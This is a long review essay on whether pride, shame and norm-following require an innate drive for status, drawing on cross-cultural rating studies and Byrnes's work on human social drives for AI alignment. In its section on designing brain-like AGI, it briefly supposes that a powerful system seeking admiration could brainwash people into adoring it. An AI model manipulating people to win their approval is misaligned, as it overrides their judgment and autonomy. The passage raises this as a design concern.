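# Whether pride, shame and norm-following can exist without an innate status drive

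## The question and the terms it turns on

People care what others think of them and where they stand relative to one another. They feel pride when something reflects well on them and shame when it reflects badly. They also follow the norms of their groups and imitate people they admire. Psychologists and anthropologists disagree about whether pride, shame and norm-following grow out of an innate desire for status or could exist without one. Some artificial intelligence researchers study the same question because they want to know which human motives a machine would need in order to behave decently.

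A woman finds a wallet on a street at night when nobody is around. She posts it to the address inside without adding her name, tells no one, and feels proud as she walks home. She may hate the thought of being a thief, or she may have imagined her father's face on hearing the story. She may simply believe that people should return wallets. Or she may have been keeping up the kind of character that earns her respect elsewhere, without knowing that this was her reason. Any of these motives would lead her to return the wallet in the same way.

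A large field experiment, which Alain Cohn and colleagues published in *Science* in 2019, shows how hard it is to choose among them. The researchers had supposedly lost wallets handed to people in 40 countries. According to the University of Michigan, whose researchers took part, 40% of recipients reported a wallet with no money, 51% reported one with a small sum, and 72% reported one with a large sum. Greed would produce the opposite pattern. Michel André Maréchal, one of the investigators, attributed the result to people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves. But Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, points out that another person had just handed the recipients the wallet, apparently having decided not to keep it, whereas the finders in a similar 1948 study were alone. That person set an example and was also a witness, and a larger theft looks worse to a witness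 as well as to oneself.

### Status, rank and being liked

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015), a review of the psychological literature, defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. It adds that people grant status to someone who seems able and willing to help them reach their own goals. A confident man with no skill may therefore get it too. Status also depends on the setting, so a woman may have a great deal of it at work and little in her family.

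Rank is a person's position relative to others in a group, however they gained it. Cheng and colleagues (2013) call differences in rank a universal feature of social groups, present even among the most egalitarian foragers. Rank is comparative by definition, since one person can rise only if another falls. Respect can grow without anyone losing it, as when the members of a team all come to respect one another more.

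People reach high rank by two different routes, prestige and dominance. Prestige is rank that others grant freely, because they admire someone or want to learn from that person. Henrich and Gil-White, in *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), explain it as something people give in exchange for the chance to learn. Dominance is rank gained through fear, force or the threat of harm. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, report accumulating evidence that it matters among humans and is separate from prestige. A skilled hunter whose advice everyone seeks has prestige, and a gang leader whom everyone fears has dominance. Power differs from both because it is control over resources or punishments. A supervisor who got the job through an uncle may have a lot of power without being respected.

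Researchers define status differently. Anderson and colleagues treat "prestige" as another name for it, while Zeng and colleagues use "status" more broadly, for something that either competence or intimidation can bring. A "status drive" could therefore mean a wish for respect or a wish to be on top by any means. Anderson and colleagues leave dominance out of their review, remarking that few scholars, if any, have proposed a fundamental human need to gain influence through fear. Their evidence therefore concerns the wish for respect and provides little information about any desire to intimidate.

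The need to belong is the motive to have lasting, caring relationships and to be accepted. Unlike status, it does not involve rank. Someone may value a friend enormously without deferring to her, and a group may like a member very much while giving his opinions no weight. Social valuation, a related idea, is the weight that other people give to someone's welfare, and it can rise for everyone at once.

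Approval is another person's good opinion of someone or of something they did. Approval-sensitivity means finding others' good opinions rewarding and their bad opinions painful, with or without comparing oneself to anyone else. A child who is delighted when her teacher praises her drawing is sensitive to approval. If her delight fades when she learns that the teacher praised every drawing, she was also attending to rank.

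Pride is pleasure in something one considers to one's credit. Shame is the painful sense of being a lesser or worse person, in other people's eyes or one's own. Guilt is distress at having done wrong, usually with a wish to make amends. Norm-following is behaving as one's group expects its members to behave, whatever the motive. These definitions deliberately leave out rank. If shame were defined as the pain of losing rank, the definition would settle whether shame can exist without a concern for rank, and no experiment could bear on the question.

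### Drives, learned goals and evolved functions

An innate drive, such as hunger, is a motive that rests on a reward supplied by the genome. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, describes in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025) a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, that responds to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger and making food rewarding. A learned goal is something people come to want because it has led to other things they want, such as money, which no baby wants. An evolved function is the effect that made a trait spread through a population, and it need not figure in anyone's mind. Hunger spread because animals that ate survived, but a hungry child can want food without thinking about survival.

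The same gap may exist for pride. Suppose people who enjoyed thinking well of themselves worked harder to earn their own good opinion, and their neighbours then deferred to them, fed them better and helped raise their children. Pride would have evolved because it raised rank, but it would not follow that proud people want rank, or ever did. Much confusion in this area comes from treating an argument about why a trait evolved as a claim about what people secretly want.

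A status drive is an innate drive whose object is status or rank itself. Showing that people everywhere want status is not enough to show that such a drive exists. Byrnes argues for a "drive to feel liked / admired", which he calls closely related to status-seeking but not the same. He gives its evolutionary benefits separately from his reasons for thinking it innate. One of those reasons is that children crave admiration very early, even in situations where it brings them nothing. Another is that adults do something similar. He would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for his aims. He also thinks that the desire is common to all cultures but varies in strength between individuals, as sensitivity to pain does.

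These are reasonable grounds, though a learned goal could produce most of the same facts. A baby's first praise comes with food and comfort, so babies might learn very early to like praise by association. Learned desires can also outlast their usefulness, as when people keep wanting money long after they have any use for more. Universality is even weaker evidence. Anderson and colleagues note that status differences emerge in all human social environments, and that high status brings attention, privileges, influence and scarce resources. They argue that these conditions would produce a pervasive desire for status even if evolutionary arguments are set aside. The desire could therefore be "fundamental", as they conclude, and still be learned by each child.

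Byrnes raises a further difficulty, which is most serious for a status drive in the strict sense. He holds that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch. If so, the genome does not determine which neurons will come to represent the thought that an acquaintance finds one stupid, so it cannot simply wire those neurons to a reward. A concept as abstract as one's standing in a group looks even harder to link to a reward. The argument depends on the premise that the cortex learns from scratch, which Byrnes concedes a critic could reject.

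### Four possible answers

The simplest answer is that pride, shame and norm-following all come from a desire for status. People follow norms because doing so earns them status, and they feel pride when they gain it and shame when they lose it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes reports that a theory of this kind is common in his professional circles, and he names Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson among its proponents. According to the theory, people generally choose whatever will maximise their future prestige, and when this does not feel true to them, they are deceiving themselves about their motive because doing so helps them gain prestige. On this view, the woman who found the wallet was looking after her character, which is an asset.

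If the theory appeals to self-deception, any sincere denial of seeking status can count as support for it. Its supporters therefore need to predict where norm-following will fail, for instance among people who care little for prestige, or when there is no chance of discovery. Byrnes accepts that prestige motivates most people, sometimes very strongly, but he doubts that it explains as much as the theory's supporters think. People can be guided by how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them, even though a cartoon character can't give them status. A defender might answer that imaginary judges stand in for the parents and peers whose respect once mattered. Status would then explain where the behaviour came from, but it would no longer be the aim.

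Another possibility is that one mechanism produces status-seeking, pride, shame and norm-following. Byrnes proposes in *Social drives 1* (2025) that a single brain circuit underlies compassion and spite, and also much of status-seeking and norm-following. The relevant part here is Approval Reward, a hypothesised signal that rewards a person when someone they like or admire feels good about them. The woman with the wallet feels it when she pictures her father, and a politician feels it in front of a cheering hall. Norm-following would then not depend on status-seeking, but anyone who lost the mechanism would lose both. The balance between the two could still vary a good deal among people with the same mechanism, depending on whom each had learned to admire and what those people praised.

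The motives may also be separate systems that interact. Anderson and colleagues argue something similar about one pair, that the desire for status does not merely derive from the need to belong. Separate systems would still often favor the same behavior, because groups tend to respect members who keep their norms. Someone who wanted only respect and someone who wanted only acceptance would both have reason to return a lost wallet, at least when others could see.

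Finally, some norm-following may not require any concern for standing. Theriault, Young and Feldman Barrett (2021) describe a "sense of should", a felt obligation to match other people's expectations, or the norms of a culture, without expecting or seeking any social or material reward. They take the idea from Adam Smith, along with his argument that a person who cared only about reputation would want only to appear to comply. Compliance that no one sees must therefore have another source.

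The weak point is the word "unseen", because people are seldom certain that nobody will find out, and a faint possibility may be enough to keep them following a norm. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A person who had that experience often enough might become honest by habit and mistake the habit for obligation. The claim about obligation covers only some norm-following, so it is compatible with separate systems, and even with a common mechanism behind everything else. It contradicts only the view that status lies behind all norm-following.

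### What would tell the answers apart

The correlation between how much people want status and how faithfully they follow norms cannot show whether norm-following depends on a status drive. Let *s* be the desire for status, *n* norm-following and *a* approval-sensitivity, each scaled to a variance of one. If the desire for status drives norm-following, so that *n* = 0.3*s* plus unrelated influences, the correlation between *s* and *n* is 0.3. But if the desire for status has no effect on norm-following and both come from approval-sensitivity, with *s* = 0.6*a* and *n* = 0.5*a*, each plus its own unrelated influences, the correlation is 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3. The correlation would also be positive if separate systems produced the two, wherever groups reward norm-followers with respect. A correlation of zero would not refute the status theory either, since nearly everyone might have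 enough of the drive to keep them following norms, or the drive might lead some people to obey and others to intimidate.

The way status is measured makes this worse. Anderson and colleagues accept ratings of respect as a strong proxy for status, because the two correlate very highly (0.84 in one study). That is sensible for finding out who has status, but less helpful for finding out what people want, because someone who wants respect may want others to think well of them or to think better of them than of other people.

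In a single dissociation, one capacity or motive changes while another stays the same. An example would be people who have almost no interest in status but follow norms as well as anyone. This counts against the view that norm-following needs a status drive, though norm-following may need only a trace of the drive. A double dissociation answers that objection by adding the reverse case, people who want status intensely but can no longer follow norms. If each can fail while the other survives, neither is just a more fragile version of the other. Cases where both fail together are less informative, since one injury can damage two neighbouring systems.

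An apparent double dissociation may only reflect people's failure to notice their own emotions. In the comments on Byrnes's *Social drives 2* (2025), a reader reported having essentially no capacity for guilt but being acutely sensitive to other people's opinions. Byrnes guessed that the reader might feel guilt without noticing it, because the reader also had trouble recognising emotions in general. One anonymous self-report proves nothing either way, but the same doubt applies to any study that relies on people to report their emotions. Even with better measurement, a dissociation in adults would show that two traits are independent now, but not whether one originally came from the other. For example, a boy may learn to tell the truth for praise and still tell it at fifty, when he no longer cares about praise.

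The order of development is more direct evidence about origins. If children follow norms and show shame before they care about rank, they cannot have learned to do so from a desire for rank. Finding that they care about rank first would prove much less, because some innate drives mature late and an earlier motive need not cause a later one. Both inferences also depend on how sensitive the tests are, since a child may care about rank for a year before any test detects it.

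Researchers can also try to build an artificial agent that learns its group's norms with no reward for status. If they succeeded, they would show that norm learning does not require such a reward in principle. Human children might still learn norms differently, and we would learn nothing about pride and shame unless we had some reason to think that the agent had them.

### The designer's version

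Byrnes considers what this means for building a "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that would learn and reason much as the human brain does. Programmers could write whatever they liked into its reward function, the code that determines which outcomes count as good for it. Byrnes hopes to borrow some human social motives, which at times lead to compassion, helpfulness and respect for norms, but he lists status-seeking among those that designers probably do not want. A very powerful system that wanted human admiration might get it by brainwashing people into adoring fans. The designer therefore needs to know whether a machine can have approval-sensitivity and norm learning without the status motive, and the four answers have different implications for the design. If the good behaviour depends on a status drive, leaving out the drive removes the behaviour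 too. If one mechanism produces everything, the designer cannot remove status-seeking separately and has to work on the conditions that determine whether the same reward leads to honesty or to applause-seeking. If the systems are separate, leaving out the status system is fairly simple, except that it may have kept the others in check. If some norm-following needs no concern for standing, a designer might be able to do without the reward for approval too, at least for those norms.

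## Cross-cultural ratings of what causes pride and shame

People who don't care about rank could still feel pride and shame if these emotions are reactions to how much others value a person, but not if they are reactions to gaining and losing rank. Evolutionary psychologists have defended both accounts, and much of their evidence comes from asking people in many countries how proud or ashamed they would be of particular acts and traits.

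### Two theories

Rank theory, which Paul Gilbert, Glenn Weisfeld and Daniel Fessler have developed in different versions, traces shame to the submissive behaviour of animals that lose a contest and pride to the display of animals that win. Part of the evidence is that ashamed people slump, lower their heads, look away and speak less. *The evolution of shame and its display* (Landers and Sznycer, 2022) lists similar displays of submission in chimpanzees, pigs, lizards and stone crabs. People blind from birth adopt the same ashamed posture, so they are unlikely to have learned it by watching others. Gilbert also found that students and depressed patients who are prone to shame tend to see themselves as low in status and to behave submissively. That fits rank theory, although long experience of other people's contempt could cause both the shame and the low opinion of one's own status.

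*The true trigger of shame* (Robertson, Sznycer and colleagues, 2018) describes two forms of shame in Fessler's account. The older form comes from being in a subordinate position. The newer form, which evolved from it, comes from breaking a norm and keeps people to the standards on which cooperation depends. On this account, someone can therefore be ashamed of breaking a norm without losing rank, although the capacity for that shame began as a way of submitting to superiors.

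Social-valuation theory, the work of Daniel Sznycer, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, starts from people's need for help. Robertson and colleagues cite a study of the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon, in which 65% of people had at some time been so ill or injured that they survived only because family and friends fed them. Anyone in that position whom others did not value would have died. According to the theory, natural selection therefore favoured emotions that manage how much weight other people give one's welfare.

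Suppose a man could steal something worth *b* to him. There is a probability *p* that his neighbours would find out and help him less, a loss to him of *d*. Stealing is worthwhile only if *b* is greater than *p* × *d*. Anticipated shame is an estimate of *p* × *d*, which feels unpleasant before anyone has reacted. If the feeling is too weak, he will steal and lose more help than the goods were worth, and if it is too strong, he will pass up things worth doing. Pride works the same way for acts that others would value, making them more attractive beforehand. It also leads people to let others know what they have done and to expect better treatment afterwards.

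The two theories overlap a good deal. Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, accept that human pride and shame evolved from systems that regulate dominance and submission. They also count fear of someone's strength as one reason others give weight to that person's welfare. The remaining dispute is over what pride and shame respond to now. Posture can't settle it, because people may use an old signal of defeat to appease neighbours in a quarrel that has nothing to do with rank.

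### How well pride and shame match other people's opinions

Sznycer and his collaborators tested their theory by comparing the ratings of two groups of people. For the pride study they wrote 25 short scenarios, ranging from being trustworthy to knocking out an opponent in a public fight, and randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions. People in the audience condition imagined that each scenario was true of someone of their own sex and age ("She is trustworthy") and rated, from 1 to 7, how positively they would view that person. People in the pride condition imagined the same of themselves ("You are trustworthy") and rated how much pride they would feel. For each country, the researchers averaged the ratings of each scenario within each condition, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of 25 averages.

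A high correlation means that people expect to be proudest of the things their compatriots admire most. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so the correlation cannot result from individuals keeping their own answers consistent.

Sznycer and colleagues recruited 1,458 people in 16 countries, including the United States, Turkey, India and Japan, and analysed the answers of the 1,348 who had paid attention. Pride correlated with the opinions of the local audience at 0.82 on average, with a range of 0.72 to 0.90. It also correlated with the opinions of audiences in the other countries, at 0.75 on average. These averages are slightly inflated because the knockout scenario was rated far below the rest in several countries. Without it, they fall to 0.77 and 0.69.

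In a follow-up in the United States and India, the researchers asked other groups how happy, excited or amused the same scenarios would make them. Their conclusion that only pride matches audience opinion in this way is fair for excitement and amusement, but happiness correlated with audience opinion at 0.72 in the United States and 0.76 in India, against 0.81 and 0.77 for pride. When they entered all four emotions into one regression, happiness did not predict audience opinion in the United States, but in India it was about as good a predictor as pride. In another follow-up, they used scenarios on which Americans and Indians disagree, and people's pride no longer matched the foreign audience's opinions.

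Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016), in *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, had already used this design for shame in the United States, India and Israel. These large societies are exposed to the same media, which might explain the agreement among them. For *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*, Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018) therefore went to 15 small communities, among them Shuar foragers in Ecuador, nomadic herders in Mongolia, farmers in Nepal and fishing villages in Japan. They asked 899 people about 12 scenarios, such as being lazy or stealing from members of the community. In nearly all the communities they used a four-point scale, because many participants could not read and the field researchers doubted that finer divisions would mean much to them.

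Across the 15 communities, the correlation between shame and the local audience's disapproval averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. The figure for any one community is imprecise because there were only 12 scenarios (a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 0.95), but high correlations in all 15 are much harder to attribute to chance. Shame in one community also correlated with disapproval in the other 14, at 0.69 on average. Geographic closeness and similar languages or religions did not account for the agreement between communities.

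*Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies* (2018), a study by the same team, reported weaker results. The average correlation was 0.66 with local audiences and 0.29 across communities, so each community could still be teaching its members much of what to be proud of.

The scenarios in the earlier work differed greatly in how disgraceful they were, so the results might have reflected only obvious differences, such as that between theft and bad table manners. *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* (2023) used sets of scenarios that were about equally disgraceful, and shame still rose with the disapproval of local audiences in both the United States and India. Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020), in *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, repeated the pride and shame studies with students in Hawaii after registering their criteria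 for success. Both replications met the criteria, and the correlation for pride, among 81 students, was 0.90.

The Hawaiian students expected to be less proud of rank that comes from birth or force than of being trustworthy. On the seven-point scale, they gave trustworthiness 6.7 for approval and 6.2 for pride. Coming from a wealthy, well-connected family of high status received 4.3 and 4.2, and knocking out an opponent 3.1 and 3.8. This counts against the idea that pride simply follows dominance, but not against the idea that it follows respect, because people also respect someone they can trust. Winning a marathon received 6.0 for pride and only 5.4 for approval, but this is weak evidence for a rank theory because the gap is only about twice its standard error, and with 25 scenarios one would expect a gap or two of that size by chance.

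Sznycer and colleagues argue that pride, shame and much of what people value in one another belong to human biology, because the 15 remote communities agree but live too differently to have arrived at the same values separately. But theft and laziness cause trouble for both herders and fishermen, so parents in either group have reason to teach their children to despise them. The results make cultural contact an unlikely explanation, but they do not show that people are born with these values or with a drive for others' esteem.

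### Shame in people who did nothing wrong

The results of the rating studies may have a simpler explanation. Someone who has learned that stealing is wrong will think badly of a thief, and will also expect to be ashamed if he steals. He applies the same standard to the thief and to himself, and his shame need not depend on what others think. This is close to the attributional theory of shame, according to which people feel shame when they blame a failure on a lasting defect in themselves. To test this explanation, researchers have to find out whether people feel shame when others think badly of them for something they haven't done.

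Robertson and colleagues begin with the case of Joseph Dick, an American sailor who confessed under interrogation to a rape and murder that he could not have committed, since he was on duty aboard his ship at the time. He served 12 years and apologised to the victim's family. But Dick had come to believe that he was responsible, so a defender of the attributional theory could say that he was ashamed of what he thought he had done. The two experiments avoid this problem by making it clear to people that they are innocent.

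In the first experiment, American adults imagined being a waiter who needs change, so he puts a $50 note into the box of shared tips and takes out $50 in smaller notes. In one version he is alone. In another, two colleagues come in as he takes the money out, but they are looking for a lost phone and may not have noticed. In the third, they stare straight at him. Participants expected more shame when colleagues might have seen the waiter than when he was alone, and somewhat more still when the colleagues stared, although this last difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.09). The researchers report 277 participants, but their test statistics imply that the analysis included only about 160.

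The second experiment, unlike the rating studies, measured shame that people felt at the time. Fifty-seven female undergraduates met in small groups and then played a game on computers. Each could keep her tokens or give them to a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied and shared out equally. The experimenters told every player that the others had given all their tokens. They then told half the players, chosen at random, that nobody wanted to keep working with them, and showed them comments such as "I don't like being with people who won't help." They told the other half that everyone wanted to keep working with them.

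The excluded players reported more shame (*r* = 0.37), regardless of how much they had contributed. Among the 25 who had given all their tokens, the effect was nearly as large (*r* = 0.33), but with so few people it was only marginally significant, even on a one-tailed test. How much a player had given did not predict her shame, but this null result is weak evidence because the sample was small and players who gave little may have thought the amount reasonable. The experiment shows that rejection can cause shame in someone who has behaved as well as the rules allowed. It does not justify the paper's stronger conclusion that others' negative opinion is the one true trigger of shame, since people might also feel shame at a private failure that nobody will ever know about.

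The experiment also does not favour social-valuation theory over rank theory, because a player whom everyone rejects is less valued, loses standing in the group and no longer belongs to it. One item on the questionnaire about how devalued players felt combined respect with liking by asking whether the others had failed to see them as "a worthy and likeable person". Robertson and colleagues argue that their results for generous but rejected players are hard to reconcile with a theory that shame requires breaking a norm, but say they did not design the studies to decide between evolutionary theories.

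Fessler's comparison of Californians with people in Bengkulu, a region of Indonesia, also suggests that the link between shame and wrongdoing varies. According to Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell (2018), he found guilt-like elements in Californians' accounts of shame but not in those from Bengkulu. Californians also gave answers closer to guilt when he asked people for words similar to "shame". Fessler suggested that this overlap may be typical of individualistic cultures. If so, American research may have made self-blame look more central to shame than it is in most of the world. The comparison fits his idea that people can feel shame merely from being in a subordinate position, but it concerns what people mean by a word and does not show what causes the feeling.

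The international ratings used local translations of "shame". Kollareth and colleagues report that studies suggest the Spanish and Malayalam translations may lack the moral sense of the English word. So people in two communities who gave theft the same rating may not have had quite the same feeling in mind.

### Status gains and losses

Audiences in these studies rated how well or badly they would think of someone, which could mean liking him, trusting him or looking up to him. *Pride and shame* (Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss, 2019) used direct ratings of status, which David Buss and collaborators had collected between 1994 and 2011 from 2,751 people in 14 nations, including Eritrea, Estonia, Japan and Zimbabwe. The raters judged how 240 acts, traits and events (fewer in some countries) would affect a person's "status and reputation" among peers, on a scale from −4 to +4. The items included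 being an exceptional leader, being known as a thief and dating someone physically attractive.

The nations agreed closely about what raises and lowers status, with correlations between them from 0.79 to 0.98. Separate samples of Americans then rated how much pride (106 people) or shame (105 people) they would feel if each item described their reputation in their social group. Pride correlated with the status ratings at 0.82 to 0.94, depending on the country that supplied the status ratings and the sex of the raters. Shame correlated at −0.74 to −0.88, with a negative sign because items that lower status cause the most shame. Only Americans rated the emotions, so the study shows that Americans' feelings match other countries' views of status, but not how people in those countries feel.

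Durkee and colleagues also asked whether pride and shame are opposite ends of a single scale, as Weisfeld has suggested. They divided the items into large losses of status, small losses, small gains and large gains, and measured how steeply each emotion changed within each group. For large gains, pride rose much more steeply than shame fell, and among men shame hardly changed at all. For large losses, shame rose much more steeply than pride fell. Small gains also affected pride more, while small losses affected both about equally. They had predicted this pattern and take it as inconclusive evidence that pride and shame are distinct systems. They acknowledge that the rating scale may explain part of it. Nobody can report less than no pride, so a person who expects to feel none at being known as a thief cannot give a lower rating to something worse.

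Even if pride follows gains and shame follows losses, those gains and losses need not be in status. Durkee and colleagues treat status as a special case of social value. They hold that having qualities others value is necessary but not sufficient for keeping status, and they explain why by comparing a friend with a leader. People have room for only a few close friends, and a friend cannot side with both a person and that person's opponent, so what matters most in a friend is how much he cares about the person choosing him. A leader who organises a hunt or settles a dispute benefits everyone at once, so people should grant him status mainly for his abilities, even if he cares little about any one person.

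Durkee and colleagues noticed that their correlations were somewhat higher than those in the studies of general social value, and suggested that pride and shame may be more sensitive to status than to other kinds of value. The range of items could also explain the difference. The 240 status items ran from great losses to great gains, whereas the 25 pride scenarios in the studies of general social value were all meant to be more or less favourable. A wider range of items raises the correlation even if the relationship is equally close. Suppose pride rises by one point for every point of social value, with a random scatter of 0.75 points. If the items' social value has a standard deviation of one point, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 0.75²), which is 0.80. If the standard deviation is two points, the correlation is 2/√(4 + 0.75²), which is 0.94.

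### What would separate the theories

The largest obstacle to telling whether pride depends on status or social value is that the things that raise someone's status generally also make others care more about him. If average pride depended only on social value, and social value correlated at 0.95 with both pride and status, pride and status would still correlate at about 0.90, which is the average correlation Durkee and colleagues found. They had ratings of status but not of social value for their 240 items, so they could not check which of the two explained pride.

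The study's wording makes the problem worse. The people who judged status were told to consider "status and reputation", and the people who forecast pride and shame imagined having a reputation for each item. Durkee and colleagues chose the word "reputation" because reputation changes along with status and the word would not give away the study's purpose. But both groups were thinking about public opinion, so the study can't show whether people would be proud of something no one knows about, such as posting back a lost wallet anonymously. The shame prompts in the 15 communities were better in this respect because they did not mention what others might think.

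All the large international studies rely on people's forecasts of what they would feel. Durkee and colleagues argue that pride and shame must work in advance if they are to guide decisions, so expected feelings are part of what the theory is about. Yet a person can forecast a feeling without having it. A shameless man who has lived in a village for decades knows which acts people there find shameful, and could fill in the questionnaire as accurately as his neighbours. Even if he answered honestly that he would feel nothing, his answer would hardly change the average of 40 people. The correlations therefore show what members of a community typically expect to feel, but not whether some individuals feel shame while caring nothing for status, which is the kind of dissociation that would bear most directly on a status drive.

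A better test would use events that change rank and social value separately, and would ask the people involved what they feel at the time. Experimenters could truthfully tell every member of a team that the others now think more of all of them. Everyone would be more valued, but nobody would have risen within the team. If the members still felt proud, and were not comparing themselves with other teams, rank could not be the cause. Experimenters could also study an established member who learns that a newcomer is better at the job, but whose colleagues still need her and care about her as much as before. If she felt ashamed, that would support rank theory. The experimenters would have to measure how much rank and social value each person believed they had gained or lost, because people who hear good news about one may assume that the other has risen too.

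Pride or shame with no change of rank would be the more informative of the two results, because it is much harder to explain with a strict rank theory, though Fessler's version already allows for shame at broken norms. Robertson and colleagues include loss of status among the forms of devaluation that shame guards against, so a supporter of social-valuation theory could explain the established member's shame by saying that she expected less help in future.

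The closest thing to a separate prediction is that shame, if it protects a person's supply of help, should be stronger where friends are hard to replace, whatever the person's rank. Landers and Sznycer describe a comparison in which East Asian participants were more prone to shame than Western ones, and their belief that new relationships are hard to form partly explained the difference. This is a correlation, and a rank theorist could answer that people who can't leave a group have more reason to worry about their place in it. Durkee and colleagues call for research into whether pride and shame respond differently to people's status and to their value as friends, partners or allies.

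## Questionnaires that divide pride into kinds

Sznycer and Durkee asked people how proud they would be, treating pride as one feeling. If there are two kinds, perhaps only one depends on rank, and an average over both would hide the difference. English speakers use "pride" both for a nurse's satisfaction after a hard shift and for the manner of a man who thinks himself better than his neighbours. In *Pride*, a review of the research, Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm (2023) find a similar split in much older writing. Pope Gregory called pride the root of all evil, while Aristotle admired people who claimed what they deserved and despised those too humble to recognise their own worth.

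### Authentic and hubristic pride

The psychologists Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins published the best-known division in 2007. *The evolution of pride and social hierarchy* (Tracy, Mercadante and colleagues, 2020) describes how people listed words they connected with pride, which were then sorted into two clusters using ratings of their similarity. One cluster included "accomplished" and "confident", and the other "arrogant" and "conceited".

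Clusters of meaning might only reflect how people talk, so Tracy and Robins also asked participants to remember a time when they had felt proud and to rate how well each of 77 words described their feelings. They then ran a factor analysis on the ratings, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among many answers. If people who felt "productive" generally felt "fulfilled" too, but neither rating predicted how "smug" they felt, the analysis would place "productive" and "fulfilled" on one factor and "smug" on another. The 77 words produced two largely independent factors, which closely matched the two clusters.

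According to *Pride*, a Penn State textbook chapter, the two factors remained after the researchers statistically removed the variation due to pleasantness and intensity, so people were probably not just grouping words by how pleasant or intense the feelings were. Doctoral students also judged whether each word described a passing state or a lasting trait, and their judgements did not match either factor.

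Tracy and Robins turned the factors into two scales of seven items each. The authentic pride scale covers feeling accomplished, confident, fulfilled, productive and successful, feeling that one is achieving, and feeling that one has self-worth. The hubristic pride scale covers feeling smug, arrogant, conceited, stuck-up, egotistical, pompous and snobbish. People rate each item from "not at all" to "extremely", either for the present moment or for their lives in general. Researchers in China and South Korea found the same two factors using pride words that local people supplied, and *The German Standard and Short Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales* also reports that two factors fit its data well.

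According to the theory behind the scales, people feel authentic pride when they credit a success to something they can control, such as practice, and hubristic pride when they credit it to a fixed quality, such as talent. The early evidence for this was thin. In an experiment described in the textbook chapter, people reported more authentic pride when they credited a good result to something changeable about themselves than to something permanent, but the difference had no effect on hubristic pride. In the original data, authentic pride correlated at only 0.17 with crediting effort, and hubristic pride at 0.09 with crediting ability. These correlations account for about 3% and less than 1% of the differences between people in the two kinds of pride.

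### Links to prestige and dominance

Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2010), in *Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status*, use the distinction between prestige and dominance to explain why people might have two kinds of pride. They propose that hubristic pride, with its feeling of superiority, prepares people to intimidate others, and that authentic pride rewards the work that gives people skills that make them worth learning from.

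In their first study, 191 undergraduates answered questions about their own pride, prestige and dominance. Authentic pride correlated with prestige at 0.51, and hubristic pride with dominance at 0.48. The other two correlations were much weaker, at 0.19 between authentic pride and dominance and −0.17 between hubristic pride and prestige. But a student with a high opinion of himself may exaggerate both his accomplishments and the respect he gets, so the researchers needed someone else's view of his rank.

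For the second study, Cheng and colleagues recruited 91 men from four university sports teams. Each man described his own pride, then rated five randomly chosen teammates on dominance and prestige. Teammates largely agreed in their ratings. Authentic pride predicted prestige (a coefficient of 0.33) and had no relation to dominance (0.01), while hubristic pride predicted dominance (0.36) and had no relation to prestige (−0.01). These figures are much better evidence than the first set, but good players will feel accomplished and win their teammates' respect even if the feeling contributes nothing to the respect. Cheng and colleagues think pride may both lead to rank and result from it.

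Neither study measured how much people wanted to be respected. One item on the prestige questionnaire is "Members of my peer group respect and admire me", which someone could truthfully endorse without ever having sought respect. The dominance questionnaire comes closer to measuring a motive, since one of its items is "I enjoy having control over others." The studies also did little to separate respect from acceptance. Among the undergraduates, prestige correlated with feeling accepted by others at 0.59, more strongly than it did with authentic pride.

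### The claim that pride exists to win rank

Tracy and colleagues have since made a broader claim in their 2023 review, arguing that pride is the emotion that drives people to get ahead and attain status, and that both kinds are probably adaptations for doing so. The 2020 review gives the reasoning in more detail. People feel pride when they meet their goals for the kind of person they want to be. Society strongly influences those goals, so people generally want to be the kind of person their society values highly, and such people have status. Feeling pride is therefore a sign that they are gaining status, and pursuing that feeling leads them to do the things that bring it.

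The weakest step in the argument is the inference from being valued to having status. A village may value a reliable neighbour without deferring to her. Her pride would then track her social value, and the argument would work just as well without rank. The conclusion also concerns only pride's evolved function. People without a status drive could still seek to feel proud, and rise in status because others admire what makes them proud.

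This reading fits the experiments that Tracy and colleagues cite to show that pride motivates people. Proud participants worked longer at difficult tasks, and a generally good mood did not explain the effect. People who felt proud after resisting a temptation were better at resisting later ones. Those who expected to feel proud of dividing money fairly became more likely to treat an anonymous stranger fairly. The stranger didn't know who they were and so couldn't reward them with respect, although the experimenters still recorded their choices. Hard work and fairness often bring status, but these results don't show that the participants were seeking it.

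### Pride displays as status signals

If pride evolved to raise people's rank, the way they show it should affect how others see them. The typical display combines an expanded posture, a head tilted slightly back, a small smile, and arms either raised or resting on the hips. Athletes blind from birth make similar movements after winning a judo match, so they can't have copied them by sight. This is good evidence that the display is innate, though people could still have to learn what to be proud of.

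*Cross-Cultural Evidence That the Nonverbal Expression of Pride Is an Automatic Status Signal* (Tracy, Shariff and colleagues, 2013) compared Canadian students with villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The villagers rank people strictly by birth and age, and they disapprove of anyone who seems to claim more status than that. Nobody wears a hat in the village, because it might look like an attempt to stand above the chief, and people crouch when they pass someone who is seated. If the villagers also associated pride displays with high status, a Western taste for self-promotion would be an unlikely explanation.

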